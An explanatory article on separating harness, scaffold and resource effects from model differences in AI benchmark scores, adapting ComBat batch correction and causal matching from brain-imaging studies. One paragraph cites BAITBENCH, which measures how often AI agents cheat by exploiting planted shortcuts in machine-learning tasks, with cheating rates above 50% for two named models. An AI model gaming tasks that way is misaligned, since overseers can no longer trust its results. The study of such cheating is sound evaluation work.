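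The researchers then ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, according to the conference abstract of the same audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software*. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order) and no agent moving more than three places. Someone choosing between today's models could therefore have used either version. But if a chart of progress over time showed one model's score on 2.0 followed by another's on 2.1, a gain of several points could come entirely from the repairs.

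The gains were also uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable barely helped agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

An evaluator with old results on 2.0 and new results on 2.1 could compare models on the 61 unchanged tasks. This requires a stored result for each task, because an overall score can't be split up afterwards. Most of the 28 changed tasks were hard, so the other 61 are easier on average, and strong models will reach the maximum score sooner. If the same agent's score on the unchanged tasks differs between versions by more than chance would explain, something other than the repairs has changed.

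Some repairs look like scoring changes but require new runs. In one task, the tests required the model to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this until the repair added it. A model that failed the old version might have passed if it had known the rule, and regrading its old answer cannot show whether it would have.

### Prompts, scaffolds and computing resources

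*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of whether changing the computing resources affects benchmark scores when the model, the prompt and the tasks stay the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the test after its engineers noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

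The cause was how the two systems enforced memory limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut a task down as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly. Both systems had the same specification, so a record of the recommended memory would not have revealed the difference.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same.

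| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement (1×) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount (3×) | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented errors, which fell by nearly two-thirds. Success rates barely moved, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The model could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. The tighter limits had ruled out these approaches, so the benchmark was now a different test that put less weight on solutions that use few resources.

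The safest way to handle crashed attempts is to rerun them with more memory. Deleting them can inflate the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 500 of 1,000 attempts and 58 crash. Counting the crashes as failures gives 50%, and deleting them gives 53%. If most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, as in Anthropic's data, 50% is closer to the truth.

The effect of resources depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction across several of its own models but varied in size, and it did not rigorously test other developers' models. It recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

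Time limits can matter even more, and they interact with the scaffold. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one scaffold than in another, but a longer time limit closed the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limit reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. The weaker scaffold scored lower mostly because it was slower. An evaluator who changes the scaffold and the time limit in one upgrade therefore can't find the total effect by measuring each change alone and adding the results. ComBat can treat the whole upgrade as one batch, but its estimate will apply only to that combination.

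Terminal-Bench 4.0 reduces this problem by giving every task eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never use up. When a time limit no longer affects results, later changes to it won't affect them either.

Prompts seem to matter less, at least on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) for an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

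### What to record about each run

Every one of these decisions depends on what the evaluator recorded at the time. A useful record includes:

- **The model:** the exact checkpoint, the company that served it and the interface used to reach it. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one, according to Epoch AI.
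- **The instructions and settings:** all prompts, the temperature and the amount of reasoning the evaluator asked for.
- **The scaffold:** its version and the tools it gave the model.
- **The resources:** limits on time, tokens, processors and memory. For memory, Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed amount and the amount at which the system shuts the task down.
- **The tasks:** which ones ran, and in which version. OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.
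- **The scoring:** the version of the scoring code and of any second model that acted as a judge or a simulated user.
- **Every attempt:** the date, the full output, the result and the reason the attempt ended. Epoch AI found that some companies serving open models returned error messages or cut-off answers, which would otherwise look like wrong answers.

A shared format makes such records easier to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes one with five blocks of information: the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, the scores and what they mean, and, optionally, the output for each task. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults. For tests of agents, it also covers the tools and the isolated environment the agent worked in.

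The format's motivating example is a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, whose published scores on one multiple-choice benchmark include both 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the harness. The format stores conflicting results like these side by side, with the settings that might explain them.

By May 2026, the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many of its records lacked details of how the scores were produced. IBM Research reports that model providers identified the platform that served the model only 2% of the time, and gave settings such as the temperature less than a quarter of the time. ComBat requires a batch label for each score, and nobody outside the original team could assign one to most of these scores.

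### Batches, features and subjects

After the exact repairs, the evaluator can arrange the remaining scores in a table with one row for each checkpoint on each harness version. An invented example might look like this:

| Model line | Checkpoint | Release date | Harness version | Coding | Science questions | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | January 2025 | 1 | 41% | 62% | 30% |
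| A | A2 | August 2025 | 1 | 55% | 70% | 44% |
| A | A2 | August 2025 | 2 | 61% | 70% | 47% |
| B | B1 | October 2025 | 2 | 58% | 73% | 49% |

Each harness version is normally a batch, but versions whose differences don't affect scores should share one. Runs with different memory or time limits belong in different batches, even if the harness code is identical. If an evaluator splits the data too finely, some batches will hold only one or two checkpoints. A batch that is too broad will apply the same correction to runs that need different ones.

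ComBat needs several features (benchmarks or task categories) because it estimates how much a batch's shifts vary across them. *Site effects how-to and when*, a review of methods for correcting differences between scanning sites, gives a formula for this variance that divides by the number of features minus one, which is zero for a single benchmark. With three benchmarks, the formula works but the estimate is very uncertain. Splitting a benchmark into categories gives ComBat more features, but each one is noisier because it contains fewer tasks.

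The features also have to be comparable. An evaluator might correct coding and web-research tasks together, because both rely on the scaffold, and leave out multiple-choice quizzes that never use it.

The subjects are model lines, so repeated runs of one checkpoint don't count as extra subjects. An evaluator who runs five models ten times each still has only five models, so it makes sense to average the repeated runs before filling in the table. The same applies to one checkpoint tested at several levels of reasoning effort.

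Many tables will have gaps, because evaluators add new benchmarks and retire old ones. According to the review, the widely used ComBat software by Fortin and colleagues can't process missing values, but a later version can.

The evaluator also has to choose the scale on which to report the corrected scores. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, point out that standard ComBat adjusts everything towards an average that shifts as new data arrive. Every harness upgrade would therefore change all the corrected scores already published, including those of models nobody had retested. Jodoin and colleagues prefer to adjust each site separately to one fixed, well-populated reference. For benchmarks, a good reference would be the harness version with the most checkpoints and the widest range of release dates, even if it isn't the newest.

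### Why log-odds work better than percentages

ComBat ignores the floor and ceiling of percentages. The usual remedy in statistics is to convert each success rate $p$ into log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds scale runs to infinity in both directions. The same shift in log-odds changes the success rate by fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%. After the correction, the evaluator converts the values back into percentages, which always fall between 0% and 100%.

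METR already uses the log-odds scale. In its model, a system's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the task's length.

Log-odds bring problems of their own. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator needs an adjustment. A common one adds half a success and half a failure, so that $k$ successes in $N$ tasks become

$$\ln\frac{k+0.5}{N-k+0.5}.$$

Noise also grows towards the ends of the scale. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. With 100 tasks, this is 0.20 at a success rate of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. ComBat assumes that each feature is equally noisy for every subject in a batch, so a few models near the ceiling could distort its estimates. It is better to remove a benchmark from the table once most models score above about 95% on it.

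Such extreme results can strongly affect an estimate. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The estimate fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had been making the fitted curve too shallow.

Nor do log-odds guarantee that a harness shifts every model equally. For the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues fitted the line

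$$\text{score on 2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{score on 2.0}.$$

This predicts a gain of 3.7 points for an agent at 40% and 4.9 points for an agent at 70%. In log-odds, the gains are 0.15 and 0.25, which are less equal than the gains in percentage points. If some checkpoints have run on both versions, the evaluator can plot their shifts on both scales and see where they are more even. Models that respond differently to the same change are a problem on either scale.

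Single tasks should not be used as features. One attempt at a task either passes or fails, so the errors around any prediction can take only two values, whereas ComBat assumes that errors are normally distributed. If every checkpoint in a batch passes a task, the raw estimate of spread is also zero, and without shrinkage ComBat would have to divide by it. Averages over many tasks behave much better. For a model near 50%, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.2 for a category of 100 tasks and 0.4 for one of 25. The 6 points that Anthropic found between its extreme settings correspond to about 0.24 on the same scale, so an evaluator would struggle to see an effect of that size in a category of 25 tasks.

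### One faulty benchmark among ten

Shrinkage undercorrects a feature with an unusual shift, so it works poorly for software faults, which often affect only one benchmark. For example, a new harness version might incorrectly parse the answers to one set of questions.

Suppose that an evaluator has ten benchmarks and that four checkpoints have run on the new version. The fault lowers scores on one benchmark by 2 standard deviations and has no effect on the other nine. To keep the example simple, assume that the raw estimates are exactly right, so they are −2 and nine zeros. Their average is

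$$\bar\gamma = \frac{-2 + 9 \times 0}{10} = -0.2,$$

and their variance is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{(-1.8)^2 + 9 \times (0.2)^2}{9} = 0.4.$$

With $n = 4$ and $\delta^2 = 1$, the shrinkage formula gives the faulty benchmark an estimated shift of

$$\gamma^* = \frac{4(0.4)(-2) + 1(-0.2)}{4(0.4) + 1} = \frac{-3.4}{2.6} = -1.31,$$

and gives each of the sound benchmarks

$$\gamma^* = \frac{4(0.4)(0) + 1(-0.2)}{4(0.4) + 1} = \frac{-0.2}{2.6} = -0.08.$$

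ComBat therefore raises the faulty benchmark's scores by 1.31 standard deviations instead of 2, and raises scores on each of the nine sound benchmarks by 0.08 instead of 0. The ten corrections add up to the right total, 2, but ComBat applies about a third of it to the sound benchmarks. If one standard deviation is 0.5 in log-odds, a model that should score 50% on the faulty benchmark will score only about 41% after the correction. On each sound benchmark, it will score about 1 point too high.

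The average over all ten benchmarks would look almost perfect, so an evaluator who checked only the average would miss the problem.

More checkpoints help. With 40 instead of four, ComBat would correct the faulty benchmark by 1.89. Switching off the shrinkage would also solve the problem in this example, and *Site effects how-to and when* describes a mode that uses the raw estimates. But real estimates from four checkpoints are noisy, with a standard error of 0.5 standard deviations, and without shrinkage all of that noise would enter the corrected scores.

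It is better to look at the raw shifts before running ComBat. If one benchmark's shift is very different from the rest, the evaluator should look for a fault in that benchmark's prompts, tasks or scoring. Often they can undo the fault exactly. If they can't find the cause, they can leave the benchmark out of the pool and estimate its shift separately.

### How many models does ComBat need?

Brain researchers disagree about how many subjects ComBat needs, partly because they have different standards for success. In a resampling experiment, Kim and colleagues compared samples of various sizes with the full group of 358 participants from two studies. They called a sample size stable if, in at least half of the brain regions, the estimated effect of age stayed within one standard error of its value in the full group. This required more than 162 participants in total, or about 252 for every region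 to pass. The average ages in the two studies also had to be within 4 years of each other, or within 2 to be safe.

These thresholds may not apply exactly to other data. A sample of 252 from a group of 358 contains most of the group, so its results are bound to resemble the full group's. The thresholds might have been higher with a larger pool of participants.

Jodoin and colleagues took scans of 441 healthy adults, kept 100 as a reference, and altered the measurements of the others as if they came from a different scanner, so they knew what a correct result would be. They then fitted ComBat to between 2 and 341 of the altered cases and measured how well it corrected altered cases it had not seen. With fewer than eight cases, the correction worked much better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. Results were reasonable with 16 to 32 cases and close to the best possible with 64.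 When the cases covered only 10 or 20 years of age, the correction often failed for people outside that range, but it worked well when they covered more than 40.

Some researchers treat these numbers as a reason not to use ComBat. Argiris, Stern and Habeck (2025), in *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, had 595 brain scans from one scanner, 108 from a second and 11 from a third. They rejected ComBat, citing a guideline of 16 to 32 subjects per batch. Instead, they used an ordinary regression with a separate baseline for each person.

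At the other extreme, *A transfer learning approach to facilitate ComBat-based harmonization of multicentre radiomic features* describes ComBat as robust with as few as five samples per batch. This is probably true in the sense that ComBat handles five samples better than cruder methods do, but Jodoin and colleagues' experiment suggests that the shift it estimates from five cases often won't be close to the true one.

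Most AI evaluations fall at the low end of this range, and the three examples here are all far below 162. HELM's toxicity test covered 37 models, enough to meet the 16-to-32 guideline. The large and expensive audit of Terminal-Bench covered 19 agents, some of which shared a model. The medical study by Wang, Zhao and Ding covered five models.

A rough calculation shows what small numbers mean for benchmark scores. Suppose that among models released at about the same time, two-thirds score between 27% and 73%, which is a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If 16 models have run on the old harness and 16 different ones on the new, chance differences in their ability give the estimated harness effect a standard error of

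$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{16}} = 0.35,$$

or about 9 percentage points for a model near 50%. Anthropic's 6-point effect would disappear in that noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 200 models on each version. Pooling across benchmarks would not remove much of this error, because the benchmarks share it. Running the same 16 models on both versions, as anchors, would help far more.

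The advice about age may be even harder for evaluators to follow. Kim and colleagues' participants were between about 60 and 92 years old, so a gap of 4 years was an eighth of the range. The equivalent gap for checkpoints released over three years is four and a half months. If an evaluator switches harness once a year and tests only new models on the new version, the average release dates of models tested on consecutive versions will be about a year apart.

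## When harness version and checkpoint change together

Checkpoint A scores 60 on the old harness, and checkpoint B scores 70 on the new one. Let $m$ be B's advantage over A when both run on the same harness, and let $h$ be the effect of the new harness. The two scores give the evaluator one equation with two unknowns:

$$m + h = 10.$$

Every split of the 10 points fits the scores equally well, even one in which B is the worse model ($m = -5$, $h = 15$). Harness effects can be this large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which a new harness alone raised a model's score by 7 to 16 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

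### What ComBat does with the two checkpoints

With only one score on each version, ComBat can't standardise the data, because its regression fits both scores exactly and leaves no errors from which to estimate a standard deviation. So suppose the evaluator ran each checkpoint five times on ten equally noisy benchmarks, and B's average was 10 points higher on every benchmark.

Without covariates, ComBat attributes the whole difference to the harness. It removes all 10 points, and both checkpoints come out at 65.

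The obvious fix is to list the checkpoint as a covariate, so that ComBat preserves its effect. The regression then works from a table like this, which statisticians call a design matrix:

| Runs | Old harness | New harness | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical. Adding 3 points to the harness effect and subtracting 3 from the checkpoint effect doesn't change any prediction, so the regression has infinitely many solutions. ComBat's rule that the shifts sum to zero doesn't single out one of them, because it only determines how the scores are split between the overall mean and the shifts.

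One widely used ComBat program checks for this problem and stops with an error message and an instruction to remove the covariate and run it again. An evaluator who does so will get the result in which all 10 points disappear. The program detects only exact redundancy. If the covariate is the release date and several checkpoints were run on each harness version, the columns are usually not exactly redundant, and the program runs without an error.

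Shrinkage can't supply the missing information either. Suppose the evaluator assumes before seeing the scores that model differences and harness effects are both centred on zero, with standard deviations $s_m$ and $s_h$. If the scores are precise, the best estimate of the harness effect is

$$\hat h = 10 \times \frac{s_h^2}{s_h^2 + s_m^2}.$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, the harness gets 5 of the 10 points. If model differences are typically twice as large as harness effects, the harness gets 2, and if they are half as large, it gets 8. The split depends on the evaluator's assumptions because the scores determine only the total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) makes the same point about hierarchical priors, the kind ComBat uses for shrinkage. It says that such priors can produce estimates but "cannot supply empirical identification" where no runs connect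 the things being compared.

Pooling results across benchmarks doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because every benchmark shares it. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that harness effects won't cancel out over enough benchmarks, because they don't average to zero.

More tasks don't help much either. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds. They estimated how reliably the benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097.

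Careful evaluators also end up with confounded runs. In February 2026, version 2.0.2 of Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified harness added new editing and command-line tools for OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1. Epoch AI expected no change to existing scores, because the tools did not apply to any model it had already tested. But when those newer models are compared with their predecessors, both the model and the tools differ.

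In other evaluations, the confounding is part of the design. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat by taking shortcuts that researchers planted in machine-learning tasks. Each model ran in its native harness, so the paper calls model and scaffold "confounded by construction". To separate them, the researchers re-ran two models in a shared harness, OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 50.9% to 58.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the paper reports no significant effect of scaffolding. But the gap between the models shrank from about 20 points to 9, so attributing the original gap to the models alone would be risky.

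### Chains of shared checkpoints

Labour economists face a version of this problem when they try to tell whether a worker's high wage reflects the worker's skills or a generous employer. If a firm's employees never work anywhere else, economists can't separate the two. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) explains that they can compare firms only within a connected set, in which moves by workers link every firm to every other, either directly or through other firms.

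The same test works for harnesses. Suppose no checkpoint ran on both version 1 and version 3. Checkpoint C scored 50 on version 1 and 54 on version 2, and checkpoint D scored 60 on version 2 and 67 on version 3. If each upgrade affects all checkpoints equally, going from version 1 to version 3 adds $4 + 7 = 11$ points. The evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how models improve over time, because the calculation compares each checkpoint only with itself.

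Each link adds noise, though. If every score has a standard error of 2 points, a harness effect estimated from one checkpoint that ran on both versions has a standard error of 2.8 points, and an effect estimated from a chain of two such checkpoints has a standard error of 4 points.

To find a connected set, the evaluator starts with one checkpoint and adds every harness version it ran on, then every other checkpoint that ran on those versions, and so on until nothing new appears. Any run left over belongs to a separate set. Economists usually analyse only the largest connected set, which leaves out some small firms and their workers. An evaluator who did the same would leave some old models off the chart.

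Even in a connected set, the estimated difference between two scaffolds can depend on a single model. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the programming benchmark USACO has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 model-scaffold combinations, so only one model can have run in both scaffolds. If its result in either scaffold was unusually good or bad, the estimated difference will be wrong by the same amount. Hardy and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing all nine benchmarks together, since many models and scaffolds appear in more than one.

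### What a time trend assumes

If no checkpoint was run on both harness versions, an evaluator may still be able to use the release dates. Models tend to improve over time, so one could fit a trend to the scores and treat any jump at the upgrade as the effect of the harness. That effect can be estimated because date and harness version are separate columns in the regression, but the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the trend.

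Suppose that six checkpoints come out at equal intervals, numbered $t = 0$ to $5$, and that their true scores are $40 + t^2$. The evaluator changes the harness after the fourth checkpoint, and the change has no effect at all. The evaluator then fits

$$\text{score} = a + bt + h \times (\text{new harness}),$$

where the last term is 1 for the new harness and 0 for the old one. The best fit has a slope of 3.5 points per checkpoint. The average score is 17 points higher on the new harness, and the average checkpoint number is 3 higher, so

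$$h = 17 - 3 \times 3.545 = 6.4.$$

The regression has found a harness effect of 6.4 points where none exists. It fits a straight line to a curve that gets steeper, and the harness term absorbs much of the difference. If the evaluator subtracts this "effect" from the new scores, the chart changes as follows:

| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Old | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
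| True score | 40 | 41 | 44 | 49 | 56 | 65 |
| "Corrected" score | 40 | 41 | 44 | 49 | 49.6 | 58.6 |

Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the model improved by 7 points, but the corrected chart shows an improvement of 0.6. The correction hides a quarter of the total progress.

The evaluator would have little reason to suspect this. The regression explains 96% of the variation in the scores, and its largest error is 2.7 points, which could easily be noise on a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. The standard error of the harness effect is about 4 points, so a significance test wouldn't find an effect, but ComBat subtracts its estimate without running such a test. Converting the scores to log-odds, which the previous section recommended for other reasons, doesn't help, because the last score still falls from 65% to 59%.

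The error can also go in the other direction. If scores rise quickly and then level off (40, 49, 56, 61, 64, 65), the same regression gives a harness effect of −6.4, and removing it adds progress that never happened. This may be more common, since progress on most benchmarks eventually slows.

Adding a $t^2$ term to the regression solves the problem in this example, and the estimated harness effect becomes exactly zero. But a more flexible curve makes the harness effect harder to estimate, because the curve can fit more of any jump. If every score has a standard error of 2 points, the harness effect has a standard error of 3.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with the curve. With the curve, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points in each direction, wide enough to include most harness effects that evaluators worry about.

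### Longitudinal ComBat with curves

Longitudinal ComBat also assumes straight-line covariate effects. *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi-Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations* (Desai, Shou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight lines with smooth curves and keeps a separate baseline for each person. The method builds each curve from many small pieces and penalises bending, so the curve stays close to a straight line unless the data clearly support another shape. The remaining steps, including the shrinkage, are the same as in other forms of ComBat.

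The researchers compared their method with longitudinal ComBat and with ComBat-GAM, which fits curves but ignores the fact that some scans come from the same person. They simulated 20 brain features for 200 people with five visits each, divided equally between two scanners. The features followed one of five patterns with age: a straight line, an accelerating decline, a rise that levelled off, a fall that levelled off, or a bump. The researchers also varied how much the ages on the two scanners overlapped:

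| Overlap | Ages on scanner 1 | Ages on scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10–35 | 30–90 |
| Moderate | 10–40 | 30–90 |
| High | 10–60 | 30–90 |
| Full | 10–90 | 10–90 |

They created 100 datasets for each combination of pattern and overlap, corrected them, and tested whether any scanner effects remained. The new method removed all of the shifts and most of the differences in spread, whatever the pattern or the overlap. Longitudinal ComBat did about as well when the true pattern was a straight line, but often left shifts when it was a curve. In another test with the accelerating decline, significant shifts remained in 89% of cases after longitudinal ComBat and in none after either of the methods that fit curves. ComBat-GAM, however, left significant differences in spread in 90% of cases, compared with 12% for the new method and 7% for longitudinal ComBat.

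In a simulation with no scanner effects, longitudinal ComBat introduced substantial shifts between the scanners when the true pattern was a curve, while the new method did not. This is the most worrying result for evaluators. It is the same kind of error as the false harness effect of 6.4 points. The simulation tested only full overlap, which should be the easiest case because a straight line then misses the curve in roughly the same way on both scanners.

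Fitting curves helped most when the ages overlapped little, although for shifts, the role of overlap depended on the pattern. Even the low-overlap setting had five years of overlap in a range of 80. For checkpoints released over three years, the equivalent would be about two months of testing new models on both harness versions. An evaluator who replaces the harness and tests only later models on the new version has no overlap, and the simulations did not cover that case.

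The evaluator would also have far less data. Each simulated feature had 1,000 measurements, enough to show how the curve bends, but six checkpoints are too few to show that reliably.

The method still assumes that the true trend is smooth, which Desai and colleagues list as a limitation. Brains rarely change abruptly from one year to the next, but models can improve abruptly when a developer adopts a new training method. Suppose a real jump of 8 points happens between the last checkpoint on the old harness and the first on the new one. A smooth curve can't follow the jump, so the regression will attribute most or all of it to the harness. Desai and colleagues also leave participants who switch scanners to future work, although their scans would provide the most information about the difference between scanners.

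### Batch effects as causal effects

A better-shaped trend reduces one kind of error, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the data can answer the question. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, treat this as a causal question. They define a batch effect as the difference that the scanner itself causes. The evaluator's equivalent is the difference between the score a checkpoint got on one harness and the score it would have got on the other.

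They distinguish four approaches, which depend on different assumptions:

| Approach | What the evaluator would do | When the result is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Compare average scores on the two versions, as ComBat does without covariates | The same kinds of checkpoints ran on both versions |
| Conditional | Use ComBat with covariates such as the release date | The same kinds ran on both, or the regression has the right shape even where only one version has data |
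| Adjusted | Keep only checkpoints that have a close counterpart on the other version, then use ComBat | The recorded properties include everything that affected both the choice of version and the score |
| Crossover | Run every checkpoint on both versions | The checkpoints themselves stay the same |

Because people change between visits, Bridgeford and colleagues recommend that crossover studies randomise the order of the scanners or measure whatever may have changed. Stored checkpoints do not change between evaluations, so they need neither precaution.

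The adjusted approach depends on three conditions from causal inference. The first, *consistency*, means that each checkpoint has one definite score on each version, and that the recorded score is the one for the version it ran on. If the evaluator changed a time limit during the year without changing the version number, a checkpoint could have two different scores on version 2.

*Positivity* means that every kind of checkpoint had some chance of running on either harness version. It fails if the evaluator switches to a new harness on 1 March and tests only models released after that date on it, because no earlier model could have run on it. It can also fail for technical reasons. When METR moved to a new set of tasks and new evaluation software in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026),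 some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

*Ignorability* means that, among checkpoints with the same recorded properties, the choice of version had nothing to do with how well they would score. To save effort, METR also sensibly left out models that were far from the frontier when they came out, since these were unlikely to change the trend. If someone had only the new results for the 14 models and only the old results for the other 19, then among models of the same age, the stronger ones would tend to have the new results. The new setup would therefore seem to raise scores even if it had no effect.

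An evaluator can check positivity by plotting the model release dates for each harness version. Ignorability is harder to check, because the property that matters may not be in the records. Adding covariates makes ignorability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. For example, evaluators may have run both versions on models released in the same months, but not on models of the same size from the same developers.

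### Matching before ComBat

Bridgeford and colleagues' method, Matching cComBat, discards the measurements that have no counterpart before it corrects the rest. First, it uses the covariates to estimate each participant's probability of being in each batch, and drops participants who were very unlikely to be in one of the batches. It then takes one study as a reference and pairs its participants with people from the other studies who match them exactly on properties such as sex and are very close in age. Finally, it fits ComBat to the matched participants.

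The researchers compared this matching method with other forms of ComBat in simulations of 1,000 measurements from two batches. Every method worked when the true pattern was a straight line, however little the batches overlapped. When it was a curve, both ordinary ComBat and ComBat-GAM estimated the batch effect incorrectly unless the overlap was nearly complete. With very little overlap, the batches were about as far apart after the correction as before it. Matching performed nearly as well as a method that was given the true pattern.

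The poor result for ComBat-GAM seems to conflict with Desai and colleagues' finding that smooth curves removed shifts even at low overlap, but the simulations used different patterns and defined success differently. Bridgeford and colleagues measured how far the corrected data were from the known truth, while Desai and colleagues tested for leftover effects using a model much like the one in their method. The first test is stricter, so evaluators probably shouldn't rely on flexible curves to make up for a lack of overlap.

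Matching greatly reduces the number of measurements, as a worked example for the accompanying software shows (Bridgeford, 2025, *Matching Conditional ComBat*). The software can also apply the correction to unmatched measurements within the range where the batches overlap. Bridgeford warns against applying it to measurements with covariates outside that range, because the correction would then depend on extrapolation again.

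By default, the software stops with an error if fewer than 30 measurements remain. Bridgeford and colleagues say 30 is a convention rather than a strict criterion, but few AI evaluations would have that many left.

### When the right answer is "no answer"

Bridgeford and colleagues consider "no answer" a legitimate result. To see how often it occurs, they analysed 27 collections of brain scans from more than 1,700 people. Many collections covered a narrow range of ages, and several included only women. For each of the 351 pairs of collections, they asked whether the brain measurements differed after allowing for age, sex and continent.

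The conditional test, which adjusts for the covariates without matching, detected a difference 26.9% of the time. The matching-based test produced no result for 242 of the pairs because fewer than 30 measurements remained after matching. It detected a difference in 66.1% of the other 109 pairs.

The conditional test almost never found a difference when the collections overlapped little or came from different continents. In those cases it had almost no comparable people to work with, so the results don't show that the collections had no batch effects. Likewise, if no similar checkpoints ran on both harness versions, a statistically insignificant harness effect is not evidence that the upgrade was harmless.

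The researchers also compared men's and women's brain connections in five North American collections with similar participants. After matching, the 100 strongest sex differences overlapped less with those in the uncorrected data than they did after the other ComBat methods. The choice of method therefore affects the result, but this comparison can't show which method was right because nobody knows the true differences. Matching can also balance only recorded properties, which here were just age, sex and continent.

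"No answer" refers only to the comparison between batches, so an evaluator can still compare checkpoints that ran on the same version. For studies with too little overlap, Bridgeford and colleagues suggest analysing each dataset separately and then combining the conclusions. An evaluator could likewise estimate the rate of improvement on each harness version and compare the rates, without claiming to know how far apart the two lines are. (This assumes that the harness shifts all checkpoints on a version about equally.)

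### A brain study that declined to use ComBat

Argiris and colleagues followed adults aged 20 to over 80 for up to 12 years and scanned their brain activity in as many as three waves. One wave came almost entirely from a single scanner. The researchers gave this imbalance, along with the small number of scans from one machine, as a reason not to use ComBat. They feared that ComBat's estimates would be biased or unstable when the waves differed so much in size or in the people they included, and that shrinkage would worsen the problem.

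The regression they used instead avoids the shrinkage, but the confounding remains. It has separate terms for the scanner and the wave. If nearly everyone in a wave was scanned on the same machine, the columns for that wave and that scanner are almost identical, and only the few exceptional scans can separate their effects, whichever regression is used.

The damage to Argiris and colleagues' main result may be limited, because they tested whether brain activity changes differently over time in younger and older people. A scanner that shifted everyone's readings equally would not create such a difference. For the same reason, a harness upgrade that shifts every model's score equally doesn't affect which of two models scores higher on the new version.

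### A checklist for separating the two causes

An evaluator can go down the following table and stop at the first row that fits. The table compares two harness versions at a time, so an evaluator may have to use it several times for a long-running chart.

| Which checkpoints ran on which version? | Verdict | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unchanged checkpoint ran on both versions, or a chain of such checkpoints connects them | Separable | The upgrade affects other checkpoints about as much as the shared ones, and there are enough shared ones to average out the noise |
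| Different checkpoints ran on each version, and the evaluator assigned them at random | Separable | The number of checkpoints, which has to be large because chance differences in ability add noise |
| Different checkpoints ran on each version over the same period, but not at random | Separable only by assumption | Among checkpoints with similar recorded properties, the choice of version had nothing to do with ability |
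| One version replaced the other, with several checkpoints before and after | Separable only by assumption | The trend has the shape that the evaluator chose, and no real jump happened at the switch |
| Each version has only one checkpoint, or each developer's models ran only in that developer's harness | Not separable | Nothing in the scores |

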